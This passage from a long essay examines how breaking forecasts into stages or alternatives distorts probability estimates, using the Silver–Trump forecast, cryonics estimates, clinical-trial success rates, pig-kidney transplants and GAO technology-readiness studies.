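Costello and Watts (2016), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, recount the best-known example, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. Participants read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. More than 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

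A marble player who put the chance of seven reds at 60% would overestimate it, but would not commit the conjunction fallacy, because 60% is still below the 90% chance of one red. Costello and Watts report that rates of the fallacy range from about 10% to 85%, depending on the material. It is most common when an unlikely statement is paired with a likely one that makes it more believable.

Tversky and Kahneman thought people were judging resemblance, since Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller. Resemblance cannot be the whole explanation, though. Costello and Watts describe experiments by Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen in which people made the mistake just as often about the eyes and hair color of imaginary aliens, for whom they had no stereotype.

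Adding a detail to a forecast can make it more convincing while making it less probable. "A new alloy solves the corrosion problem and the plant opens by 2045" may sound more likely than "the plant opens by 2045" because it gives a reason. But adding a condition can only lower the probability or leave it unchanged.

### Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky argues that warnings about the conjunction fallacy have encouraged a different mistake. A critic lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each one a reasonable-sounding probability, and multiplies the probabilities until the outcome looks almost impossible. Yudkowsky's main example is an August 2015 article by the election forecaster Nate Silver about Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican presidential nomination.

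Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, which Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives as "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying the six 50% chances gives 1.6%, which he rounded to 2%.

Trump won the nomination. That alone doesn't refute the estimate, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky accepts that a low figure in August 2015 might not have been crazy. He objects to the estimates for the later stages. By March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two (0.5 × 0.5), while prediction markets, where people trade on the outcomes of events, put the chance at about 75%.

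Silver later agreed that his estimates had been too low. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, quotes his view that 2% or 5% was a mistake but 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that he admitted the early forecasts were not based on a statistical model.

A modest change at each stage is enough to produce the seemingly large gap between 2% and Silver's revised figure. Six stages at 68% each give 10%, and six at 73% give 15%.

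Yudkowsky attributes results like this one to people conditioning too weakly on earlier successes, overlooking alternative routes, and giving every stage a middling probability.

### Conditioning on a surprise

Yudkowsky suspects that Silver asked how the Trump he knew in August 2015 would fare in the spring. Silver should have asked how Trump would fare if by then he had survived months of scrutiny, won early states and outlasted most of his rivals. Silver certainly knew the rule about conditional probabilities, but Yudkowsky argues that imagining a success changes people's minds much less than seeing one.

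All six stages also depended on "The Party Decides", the theory that party insiders largely settle nominations, so an error in that theory would have affected every stage. According to Princeton Election Consortium's *Thoughts on Faulty Priors*, analysts who had committed themselves to the theory found it hard to accept what the polls showed.

Such an assumption links the stages as the price of electricity linked the plant's five technologies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster gives the theory an 80% chance of being right. If it is right, Trump has a 40% chance of passing each stage. If it is wrong, he has a 90% chance at each. Seen from August 2015, every stage has a 50% chance (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90%), as in Silver's article. But the chance of passing all six is 0.8 × 0.4⁶ + 0.2 × 0.9⁶, or about 11% rather than 2%.

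The same numbers also explain the spring of 2016. Four successes would be much more likely if the theory was wrong, so they raise the chance that it was wrong from 20% to 86%. The chance of passing the last two stages is then 72%, close to the market's figure. This doesn't prove that the markets reasoned this way.

The forecaster in that example knows what the rival theory predicts, but in most disputes someone else holds the rival theory. Suppose a skeptic gives each of the plant's technologies a low chance and an optimist gives each a high one. If the drill and the lining are both developed, the skeptic has reason to trust the optimist more about the reservoir, even without understanding why the optimist was right about the first two.

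People rarely manage this in advance. A skeptic who imagines the world after two surprising successes usually keeps the assumptions that made them surprising. It is also much easier to accept that someone else's judgment has proved better than to work out what that person would think about the next step. The skeptic may therefore have to adopt the optimist's estimate for the later steps, or at least move toward it. How far to move depends on whether the steps test the same underlying view. An optimist who was right about drills has earned less trust on whether a regulator will license the plant than on other drilling questions.

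### Overlooked alternatives and middling estimates

Yudkowsky thinks that overlooked alternatives played no critical part in Silver's error, though he has often seen them matter elsewhere. Arbital's article, however, uses the same forecast as an example of this problem. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a contested convention, so he never had to survive the sixth. Silver multiplied by 50% for that stage as if Trump would always face a contested convention, but he would face one only if he arrived without a majority.

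Middling estimates can make the total too low even if every stage is necessary. Suppose the drill for the power plant has an 80% chance of working by 2045, and someone splits it into four requirements: the bit survives the heat, the motor survives the heat, the debris comes out, and the hole stays open. For the drill to stay at 80%, the four requirements need an average conditional probability of about 95%. Someone who gives each one 80% because it sounds sensible gets 41% for the drill. Splitting all five technologies in the same way and giving each of the twenty requirements 80% would cut the plant's chance from 33% to about 1%. Yudkowsky warns that a motivated skeptic will be tempted to list more stages.

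Readers who know about overconfidence are especially likely to set the probability of each stage too low, because they have learned to distrust figures like 95%. In March 2016, the market's price implied about a 90% chance that Trump would collect the delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win at the convention. Yudkowsky writes that these figures would have sounded overconfident without a market behind them. A forecaster who gives 50% too often is underconfident about the stages, and multiplying those estimates makes the forecaster overconfident that the outcome will not happen.

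Tversky and Kahneman's article contains some evidence for this drift toward the middle. One group had to name a value for each of 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Beijing, with only a 10% chance that the truth lay beyond it. The truth lay beyond it 24% of the time, so this group was overconfident. A second group saw the first group's typical values and judged how likely the truth was to lie beyond each. Their estimates averaged 34%, but the truth lay beyond the values 26% of the time.

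Like a forecaster given a list of stages, the people in the second group put a probability on an event that somebody else had defined. Their error was only eight percentage points, but it would compound in a chain. If each of six independent stages has a 26% chance of failing, the chance that all six succeed is 16%. A forecaster who puts each stage's chance of failing at 34% would estimate that chance at 8%. The error may well be a different size for technologies than for distances between cities.

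### Kaufman's defense of the method

The blogger Jeff Kaufman estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them) would work for him. He listed many things that could go wrong and multiplied the chances of avoiding each. Yudkowsky directed his harshest criticism at Kaufman, calling the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy.

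Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his estimates were already conditional, as he had explained in a footnote. For example, he had estimated the probability that his cryonics company would go out of business given that society had not collapsed. He had also thought a simulation of his brain was fairly unlikely to be too expensive to run, because a civilization that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers.

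The only alternative Kaufman thought worth counting was reviving the body itself instead of scanning the brain. He gave that less than a 0.1% chance because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are so toxic. He admitted a flaw in his first version, where several categories of "other" problems added up to a 75% chance of failure, but he had already corrected it in a later version. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine a string of successes and fully absorb what they would mean, and that this is a reason to put less weight on such predictions.

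One commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed how hard it is to estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded. Kaufman's estimates implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become popular and successful. That would raise the chance that somebody develops the technology for revival, and would change most of the later estimates too. Kaufman made about thirty estimates, and nobody can consider every possible explanation for each one.

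Kaufman's broader complaint was that Yudkowsky had offered only two examples, too few to tell whether the method usually helps or hurts. He pointed out that businesses often use it to predict what share of people will complete a series of steps, such as visiting a website, opening an account and buying something. He said these estimates are fairly accurate, and much more accurate than guessing the final share directly.

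Unlike Silver, a business of this kind can count the people who reach each step and measure what share of them go on to the next. Each rate is conditional on the earlier steps because it excludes people who have already dropped out. The rates also come from records, so nobody's preference for middling numbers can affect them. The example therefore supports multiplying measured rates, but it gives little support for multiplying thirty guesses about events that have never happened.

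Another commenter quoted a forecaster from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters there used the method "all the time" and that nobody thought it inaccurate. This is one person's memory, without any scores, but it is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way. Several commenters also disliked the name. It doesn't make clear whether the "fallacy" is breaking an event into stages at all or making particular mistakes while doing so, and it lets critics dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it.

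These mistakes are real, and the arithmetic shows how much they can distort a forecast. But Yudkowsky did not show how often careful forecasters make them, and a low product is not evidence that a forecaster has made one. Kaufman also thinks that listing the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy. The students in Buehler's experiments thought a great deal about steps and were still too optimistic, but they hardly ever considered what could go wrong, which is what Kaufman listed.

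### Lists of alternative routes

A list can also make an outcome look too likely. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Their main prediction was the unpacking effect, in which an event seems more probable when its description spells out the ways it could happen, and less probable when the description spells out the alternatives. For example, people tend to give "death by traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" a higher probability than "death by accident", though the two mean the same.

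Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the effect among doctors. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each of them for the probability of one outcome. The average answers were:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in the hospital | 14% |
| Leaves the hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
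| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the physicians' figures should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%. Each physician focused too much on the outcome on the page and too little on the others. The error disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Medical students in Toronto gave the same patient a 78% chance of surviving his hospital stay when asked about survival and a 21% chance of dying when asked about death, for a total of 99%.

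In another of their experiments, 59 doctors at Stanford considered a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them judged the chances of two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50%. The other half saw the same list with three more diagnoses added. They gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%, although together these covered the same illnesses as the first group's "none of the above". The first group gave gastroenteritis, which both lists named, a 31% chance, and the second group gave it 16%.

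Reliability engineers face the same problem with fault trees. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people use them. In one experiment, people divided 100 imaginary failures among the branches of a tree showing why a car might not start, such as the fuel system, the ignition system and "all other problems". Another group did the same with a tree missing three of the main branches. This group should have added the failures that belonged to the missing branches to "all other problems", but they were quite insensitive to what was missing. Presenting one branch as two also made its problems seem more important. Adding detail without splitting branches had only small effects.

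The results apply to both kinds of list. Someone who reads about ten ways deep-heat power could succeed will probably rate its chances higher than someone who reads only the conclusion, and a list of ten ways it could fail will probably have the opposite effect. Part of the change is justified if the list contains possibilities the reader had forgotten, but not if it merely splits up possibilities the reader had already counted.

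An author who wants an outcome to look likely can therefore do the reverse of what Yudkowsky describes, by giving each of many unlikely routes a little too much probability and combining them. This makes almost any outcome look probable. Readers may find it harder to catch than a long multiplication, because authors who call an outcome "disjunctive" often put no numbers on the routes.

### Which error to expect

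A model that Costello and Watts built to explain the conjunction fallacy suggests how the same person can err in both directions. They assume that people estimate a probability by recalling a sample of past episodes and counting those in which the event happened, but misread each episode with some small probability d. If the true probability is P, people correctly count a share (1 − d) × P and wrongly count a share d × (1 − P), so their average estimate is:

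(1 − 2d) × P + d

This pulls every estimate toward 50%. If d is 10%, an event with a true probability of 80% gets an average estimate of 74%, and one with a true probability of 2% gets about 12%. The error then depends on whether this happens once, when people estimate the whole outcome, or many times, when they estimate each part. The table assumes that the parts are independent, that d is always 10%, and that people who estimate the parts combine them correctly.

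| Outcome | Correct probability | Estimate of the whole | Combined estimates of the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty steps at 98%, all needed | 67% | 63% | 8% |
| Five steps at 80%, all needed | 33% | 36% | 22% |
| Three steps at 20%, all needed | 0.8% | 11% | 2% |
| Ten routes at 2%, any one enough | 18% | 25% | 71% |

The 10% is an illustration, and real forecasters will differ, but the pattern holds for any moderate value of d. Combining the parts does the most harm when the list is long and its items are nearly certain or very unlikely. For a short chain of difficult steps, multiplying the estimates for each step is much better than judging the whole chain at once, though the product is still too high.

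The formula cannot explain the marble bets, because it would put the 48% bet just below the 50% one, so anchoring has to account for them. We should therefore expect people who know the probability of each part but judge the total by feel to rate a chain too high and a set of alternatives too low. People also tend to expect their own plans to be completed too early. Once they write down a probability for every step and multiply, the risk is instead that they rate the chain too low, especially if the steps are individually likely or share a common cause.

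When a chain's product is low, it therefore helps to check whether one step or many steps make it low. Ten steps at 63% each give 1%, and so does one step at 1% with nine that are certain. A critic of the second forecast can focus on the evidence about the one uncertain step. The first forecast would rise to 11% if every step deserved 80%, but evidence about any single step is unlikely to settle whether they all do.

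## Drug development: a chain whose stage probabilities are measured

Drug development is a much larger counterpart to Kaufman's example of a business that measures how many website visitors open an account. A new drug must pass a fixed series of tests before a company can sell it, and analysts have counted how many drugs pass each one.

### The phases and their success rates

Drugs that look promising in the laboratory and in animals go through three phases of trials in people. Phase I mainly tests whether the drug is safe. Phase II tests whether it works against a particular disease, and phase III tests whether it works in larger groups of patients and compares well with other treatments. The company then asks a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, to approve the drug.

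The best-known success rates come from the *New Clinical Development Success Rates 2011-2020 Report*, which BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, produced with Informa Pharma Intelligence and QLS Advisors. The rates apply to drug programs, meaning one drug for one disease.

| Step | Programs that pass | Phase I programs that get this far |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I to phase II | 52% | 52% |
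| Phase II to phase III | 29% | 15% |
| Phase III to application | 58% | 9% |
| Application to approval | 91% | 8% |

The product of the stage probabilities, 0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91, is about 8%. Phase II has by far the lowest probability of success, 0.29, because many safe drugs turn out not to help patients.

The overall rate used to be higher. pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling* traces the decline from a widely cited 10.4%, which BIO and its partners published in 2014. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, list that figure, which covers 2003 to 2011, alongside 9.6% for 2006 to 2015. Most of the fall from 10.4% to 8% happened early in the chain. In the 2003 to 2011 data, 64.5% of programs passed phase I and 32.4% passed phase II. The chance of getting from phase III to approval has risen slightly, from 50%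 to 53%.

### Why multiplying works here

Only drugs that passed phase I enter phase II, so the phase II success rate is already conditional on success in phase I, as the chain rule requires. Forecasters therefore don't have to imagine how a drug would do after an earlier success. Silver apparently failed to imagine how Trump would do after his earlier successes.

*A modelling framework for improved design and decision-making in drug development* explains that earlier decisions select which drugs go forward, so the drugs in a later trial differ from those the company started with. For example, drugs that act on something that really drives the disease should make up a larger share in phase III than in phase II. The measured phase III success rate already reflects this selection, so it doesn't need the updating that the power plant's later steps did.

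The 9.6% estimate is also based on a large sample of 9,985 observed moves from one phase to the next, so luck with individual drugs hardly affects it.

However, the rates come from different drugs. Wong and colleagues found that a typical trial takes 1.6 years in phase I, 2.9 in phase II and 3.8 in phase III. A drug that entered phase I in 2018 probably contributed only to the first rate in BIO's table, while many of the approvals went to drugs that had started before 2011. Life expectancy has the same limitation, since it combines the current death rates of people of different ages. The 8% is a good forecast for a drug starting today only if the later rates stay roughly the same.

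The overall success rate of 13.8% is also an average over very different drugs. Wong and colleagues put the rate at 3.4% for cancer drugs and 33.4% for vaccines against infectious diseases. Cancer made up about 42% of the programs they studied, and excluding it raised the overall rate to 20.9%.

### How the method of counting changes the answer

That 13.8% is well above BIO's figures, although both measure the share of programs that go from phase I to approval. Wong and colleagues used 406,038 records of trials of 21,143 compounds between 2000 and 2015. When they applied the usual method to the same records, they got 6.9%. The choice of method changed the estimate far more than chance is likely to have, since the standard error of the 13.8% is only 0.2 percentage points.

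The usual method, which they call phase-by-phase, calculates for each phase the share of programs with a recorded trial that moved on to the next, then multiplies those shares. Their own method, path-by-path, follows each program from its first trial to its last. If the database shows a phase I trial and a phase III trial but nothing in between, they assume the drug passed phase II.

For example, suppose 1,000 programs reach phase II and 400 of them go on to phase III, but the database is missing the phase II trials of 200 of those 400. The phase-by-phase method counts 800 programs and 200 successes, a rate of 25%. The path-by-path method restores the missing 200 and gives the correct rate of 40%.

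Some of those trials never took place, because companies occasionally skip phase II, as Biogen did with its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. Wong and colleagues count such a drug as having passed, reasoning that a company skips the phase only when its phase I results are compelling. This is fair for counting how many drugs get through, but it overstates the success rate of drugs that undergo phase II trials.

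Records of failures can be missing too. Companies have tended to report only their successful trials, especially before a 2007 US law required them to register every trial. A program that failed without leaving any record can't be inferred from what came later, and omitting it makes the estimated success rate too high. Wong and colleagues tried to limit this problem by using a database that also draws on press releases, financial reports and analysts' notes.

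The path-by-path total excludes programs that are still running, even those that have reached phase III, so it does not equal the product of the separate phase rates. This probably makes the total too low, since a drug that fails in phase I is finished within a couple of years while a successful one takes much longer. Wong and colleagues counted a program as ended if nothing further had happened 360 days after its last phase I trial, 540 days after phase II or 900 days after phase III.

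The success rate also depends on whether researchers count programs or drugs. If a company tests one drug against five cancers and wins approval for one, its success rate is 20% by program and 100% by drug. When Wong and colleagues counted only the lead disease for each drug, their overall success rate rose from 13.8% to 21.6%.

Some of the widest gaps between published success rates come from differences in definitions. Wong and colleagues found a 6.2% success rate for rare-disease drugs, while an earlier report gave 25.3%. The earlier report did not count rare cancers as rare diseases. Excluding cancer raised Wong and colleagues' rate to 13.6%, and part of the remaining gap came from the method of counting. A forecaster who uses a published rate for rare-disease drugs without checking how it was calculated could therefore start with an estimate that is off by a factor of four.

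### Genetic evidence as a common cause

Drugs that pass one phase often share a feature that also helps them in the next. The best-studied example is human genetic evidence. If people who carry a particular version of a gene tend to get a disease, a drug that acts on that gene's product is more likely to affect the disease.

Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, estimate that drug mechanisms with genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it. If an unsupported program has an 8% chance of success, a supported one would have about 21%. A gap this large could come from three phases if supported drugs were only 1.38 times as likely to pass each one.

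The advantage of genetic support varies by trial phase. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found it in phases II and III, where trials test whether the drug works. *Leveraging large-scale multi-omics evidences to identify therapeutic targets from genome-wide association studies* reports a similar pattern for genes with variants that probably cause disease by altering a protein. For these genes, the advantage was a factor of 1.20 in phase I, 1.26 in phase II and 2.07 in phase III.

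King and colleagues tested whether genetic evidence predicted later successes, because genetic support might only reflect how thoroughly scientists had studied a target, perhaps after a drug against it had already worked. The evidence did predict later successes for diseases caused by changes in a single gene. Minikel and colleagues add that the advantage of genetic support grows with confidence that researchers have identified the right gene, as one would expect if the genetics itself were informative.

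Other common causes affect the whole industry. Using the phase-by-phase method, Wong and colleagues found that the overall success rate fell from 11.2% in 2005 to 5.2% in 2013 and then recovered. Rates for different disease groups largely moved together, which they took as a sign of a shared factor. They suggest several reasons for the recovery, including companies choosing drugs more carefully and medical breakthroughs such as immunotherapy, but do not establish which was responsible.

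### AI-discovered drugs, phase by phase

AI could show the opposite pattern to genetic evidence, with most of its benefit in phase I. Jayatunga and colleagues examined more than 100 biotechnology companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, 21 of the 24 compounds (88%) with phase I results succeeded. In phase II, 4 of 10 succeeded.

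*Redefining drug discovery* gives the historical phase I rate as 40% to 65%. Even at 65%, a group of 24 drugs would do this well only about 1% of the time, so luck is unlikely to explain the result. The phase II result is much less informative. If the true rate were BIO's 29%, ten drugs would produce at least four successes about a third of the time. Reviews describe 40% as close to the historical norm, and ten drugs are too few to reveal a moderate improvement.

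*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the difference to what the phases test. Success in Phase I depends mainly on whether the molecule is safe and how the body absorbs and eliminates it. Success in Phase II depends on whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, and AI has not yet greatly reduced the risk that it won't.

The phase I gain may partly reflect the choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* describes an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI-derived programs work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are already less likely. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely, sometimes for a drug in which AI helped with only one stage of the search. Many of the results also come from the companies'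 own announcements.

If AI raised the phase I success rate to 88% and nothing else changed, the chance of approval would rise from 8% to 13%. But the later rates might fall, because phase I removes some drugs that would have failed later anyway. If AI helps those drugs through, more drugs will fail in phase II. With the other rates unchanged, even a 100% success rate in phase I would raise the chance of approval only to 15%, whereas doubling the phase II rate would raise it to 16%.

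Evidence since that count is mixed. Rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease whose target and molecule both came from AI, went through a phase IIa trial with 71 patients at 21 sites in China. Patients tolerated it well, and the benefit increased with the dose. But *AI in Drug Discovery* lists several disappointments, including REC-994, a Recursion Pharmaceuticals drug that showed limited efficacy. Exscientia stopped a program after a competitor's data suggested that the approach did not work well. Exscientia and its competitor had different molecules that depended on the same biology, so the competitor's result was evidence against both.

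In 2026, the IQVIA Institute, a health-data research group, reported early evidence that AI-enabled programs at emerging companies have higher success rates. Large late-phase trials have yet to show whether the gain in phase I leads to more approvals.

### Pig organs: a chain without a record

About 90,000 people in the United States are waiting for a kidney, but deceased donors supplied only 22,000 in 2024, according to United Therapeutics, an American company that breeds pigs for their organs. Transplanting pig organs, a form of xenotransplantation, could close the gap. It needed several technologies that nobody had, and no earlier animal-organ program had succeeded, so forecasters had no transition rates to multiply.

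The main prerequisites were:

- control of rejection, both the immediate attack on a pig organ by human antibodies and the slower damage that follows
- gene editing precise enough to make pig organs more compatible with the human body
- pigs that would not infect the patient, including with retroviruses, which are written into the pig's own DNA

eGenesis, a rival company, is testing a kidney with edits for each of these problems. The edits remove three sugars that provoke the immediate attack, add seven human genes that regulate processes such as inflammation and clotting, and inactivate the retroviruses. Gene editing was therefore a common cause of progress on rejection, compatibility and infection.

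In 1997, virologists reported that the retroviruses could infect human cells in a dish, which made them look like a serious obstacle. Twenty years later, eGenesis and its academic partners produced live piglets in which gene editing had inactivated the viruses. Yet this step may not have been necessary, because monitoring patients was another way to make the risk acceptable. United Therapeutics' pigs have ten edits, which reduce rejection, improve compatibility and limit the organ's growth. None inactivates the retroviruses, but the FDA still allowed a trial, in which doctors will monitor the patients for infections from pigs for the rest of their lives.

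Rejection has been harder to overcome. Tim Andrews received an eGenesis kidney in January 2025 at 66. Mass General Brigham's *How a pig-kidney xenotransplant served as a successful bridge to human transplant* says that the kidney worked immediately and kept him off dialysis for 271 days, with no sign that any pig pathogen had infected him. After about six months he developed an infection, and his doctors reduced the drugs suppressing his immune system. Damage to the kidney's small blood vessels followed, and the organ failed. He received a human kidney in January 2026.

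NYU Langone Health reports that an earlier transplant also ended because of infection. Surgeons removed the pig kidney in April 2025, about five months after implanting it, because complications from an unrelated infection had stopped it from working properly. These cases show how two requirements can conflict, since stronger immune suppression protects the organ but exposes the patient to infection.

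Scientists are still working out why the body rejects transplanted pig kidneys. ABC News' *'Huge step forward'* (2025) describes NYU Langone research that identified immune reactions that may explain it. Surgeons had begun putting gene-edited pig kidneys into living patients more than a year earlier.

By September 2026, five patients had received eGenesis pig kidneys outside a formal trial. Three had gone more than eight months without dialysis, and one of them had passed nine months with the organ still working. A kidney that lasts nine months can keep a patient off dialysis while a human organ is found, but a permanent replacement has to last for years. Forecasts about "pig kidney transplants" could refer to either goal, although the first is much closer.

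Formal trials have only just begun:

| Trial | Organ and developer | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EXPAND | Kidney, United Therapeutics | First transplant announced in November 2025; six patients planned for the first group |
| RESTORE | Kidney, eGenesis | Cleared by the FDA for 33 patients; start expected in early 2027 |
| EXPRESS | Heart, United Therapeutics | Cleared by the FDA in May 2026, starting with up to two patients |

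The rates in BIO's table are hard to apply to these trials. Both kidney trials combine phases I, II and III in a single study, so there is no separate phase II to pass. Most phase II failures happen because the drug doesn't help patients enough, whereas these kidneys have already replaced dialysis for months and the open question is how long they can last.

Their schedules are still chains. In EXPAND, the surgeons had to wait 12 weeks between the first and second transplants. After the sixth transplant, a safety committee has to review at least 12 weeks of results before the study can continue, and the company must then discuss the data with the FDA before enlarging the study. For the heart trial, United Therapeutics (2026) has to send the first patient's results to the FDA before it can enroll a second patient.

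Delays have also occurred before trials began. ConsultantLive's *FDA Clears IND Application for EGEN-2784, a Genetically Engineered Pig Kidney* reported in September 2025 that the FDA had cleared eGenesis's trial. Two months later, *First clinical trial to test pig kidney transplants begins* (Neergaard, 2025) reported that the eGenesis trial would start "in the coming months". By September 2026, the company expected to start it in the first quarter of 2027, at least fifteen months after the FDA cleared it.

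## Space missions: several new technologies needed by one date

A spacecraft or a weapon may need several inventions at once, whereas a drug moves through its trials one at a time. Engineers cannot finish the project until the last invention works, which makes it prone to merge bias. Governments pay for most of these projects, so auditors have compared many of the promises with the results.

### GAO's study of 23 technologies

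GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999) covers 23 technologies that went into new products. Nineteen belonged to five US weapons programs. The other four came from Ford and Hughes, two of six companies that GAO picked for their success at developing advanced products quickly. Each technology's managers rated the technology readiness level (TRL) it had reached when it entered the product's design.

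The ratings ran from 2 to 9. Programs whose key technologies started at levels 6 to 8 were meeting their targets for cost, schedule and performance. Programs that accepted technologies at level 5 or below had significant overruns and delays. For four products, GAO reported the cost growth and delay up to that point, although the Comanche helicopter was still in development:

| Product | TRL of new technologies at the start | Cost growth | Schedule slip |
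|---|---|---|---|
| Antiarmor munition (US Army) | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Comanche helicopter (US Army) | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| HS-702 satellite (Hughes) | 6 | None | None |
| Jaguar car (Ford) | 8 | None | None |

The munition was designed to find tanks by their sound. When the Army launched the program, the acoustic sensor existed only in paper studies, and more than six years passed before anyone built a prototype. Four other new technologies, including the warhead and the infrared seeker, started at level 3. Program officials blamed the overruns at least partly on how little they had known about these technologies.

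The table has only two products on each side, and they are very different. A car with voice controls is easier to deliver on time than a combat helicopter, however ready its parts are. GAO chose the companies because they had done well, but it deliberately included weapons programs with and without problems. The managers also assigned the readiness levels after they knew which technologies had caused trouble.

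The Comanche allows a fairer comparison, because its technologies shared one program and one budget. The engine and the rotor started at level 5 and caused few problems. The avionics and the infrared sensor started at level 3, and about ten years later neither had passed level 5. But GAO warns that immature technology was one of many reasons for the delay, since the Army had also changed the program's scope, funding and pace to make it affordable.

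Slippage figures also depend on the start date used. Ford began work on voice controls in 1983 but didn't include them in the Jaguar program until 1995. Hughes put off its satellite until better solar cells were ready, which took over ten years. A manager at one company called this approach of developing the technology first "moving discovery to the left". GAO's table doesn't count any of this time as a delay, because it came before the product's official start.

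The approach saves money because, as industry experts told GAO, a problem costs about ten times as much to fix once product development has begun. It also makes the announced date more reliable, but it doesn't necessarily make the product arrive sooner. A 1983 forecast of when drivers would be able to talk to their cars, for example, would have had to include all sixteen years until the 1999 model.

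Most of the leading companies wanted a new technology at level 8 before they would build a product around it. Space missions usually have to start with less mature technology than Ford would have accepted, because engineers can't get a space technology past level 6 without flying it.

### Later evidence on maturity and delay

Ritschel, Drylie and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Performance in Science and Technology Programs*, summarize two later studies that agree with GAO about schedules. Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2008) found that space industry schedules were less likely to slip when the technology was more mature, and drew curves relating readiness level to the risk of a late finish. Katz and colleagues (2015) found that weapons programs were less likely to slip if their technologies had reached level 7 by the start of full-scale development, but they found no relationship between readiness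 level and cost.

GAO's later guide to readiness assessment reprints the 1999 table and adds cases. The most extreme is the Army's Future Combat Systems, a family of 14 weapon systems joined by an information network. According to GAO, 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature halfway through its schedule, after five years and $12 billion. The Army canceled it in 2011. If each of the 44 had independently had a 95% chance of being ready on time, the chance of having all of them would have been about 10%. Besides immature technology, GAO blames the program's cost, its acquisition strategy and weak oversight.

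Most large weapons programs run late, including many with mature technologies. *System Maturity Estimation During Program Execution* (Kamp and Malalla, 2019) cites a 2013 GAO finding that programs took 27 months (37%) longer than planned to deliver a first usable capability. In the paper's own sample of 48 programs, about 54% had mature technologies by GAO's standard, 41% had a mature design and 7% had a mature production process. A program with mature technologies can therefore still have years of work left.

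GAO's 2026 assessment covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programs. Defense News reports that their average time to deliver a capability has risen to more than 12 years. GAO expects it to rise further, because several programs have delayed interim milestones without changing their delivery dates. Outsiders may therefore mistake an outdated official date for a program's current best forecast.

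The same assessment found immature technologies in programs on a fast-track route that is supposed to produce a working prototype or fielded weapon within five years. Of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 did so with immature technologies, and GAO judged seven of the eight current programs immature. Shelby Oakley, a GAO director, told Defense News that this is why weapons are not arriving any faster. Her explanation is plausible, but these counts measure only how common the practice is. Measuring its effect on schedules would require comparing the delays of those 18 programs with the delays of the other 22.

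### Laboratory programs that cost more as they matured

Ritschel and colleagues studied the small research programs in which the US Air Force develops technologies before any weapon uses them. On average, the programs' costs grew by 68% and their schedules by 63%. Programs with mature technologies were less likely to run late but more likely to have above-average cost growth.

The cost result is fragile because only five programs were at level 6 or 7, the group with the high cost growth. The researchers started with 165 programs and kept 43, dropping the rest because of missing data, small groups or unfinished work. They discarded seven other comparisons because these involved too few programs for their statistical test, and the cost result has the same weakness.

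They also made 77 comparisons between readiness and performance, using a threshold that one unrelated comparison in ten would pass by chance. That would produce about eight apparent relationships even if readiness had no effect on performance. After the discards, they had five. Many of the comparisons overlap, so this isn't an exact test, but it is a good reason not to rely much on any one of those relationships.

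Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't contradict GAO. GAO looked at how ready a technology was when a product began. For its schedule result, the Air Force study used the last level a program reported, which partly reflects how well the program went. Ritschel and colleagues suggest that managers put more money into a technology that is working, and that engineers often find new and expensive problems when they try to demonstrate it. They also suggest that the laboratories may cancel disappointing projects early. A canceled project has little chance to overrun its budget, so cost growth in a laboratory can be a sign of success.

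### Selection and funding as rival explanations

Immature technologies tend to end up in the most ambitious projects, which might have run late anyway. GAO describes how this happened at the Pentagon in the 1990s. Research organizations usually had only enough money to take a technology to level 5, so its supporters often had to get it into a weapons program to fund the rest of its development. New programs competed for funds by promising unique performance at low cost. A program funded this way will probably have both unproven technology and a schedule that would be optimistic even if the technology worked.

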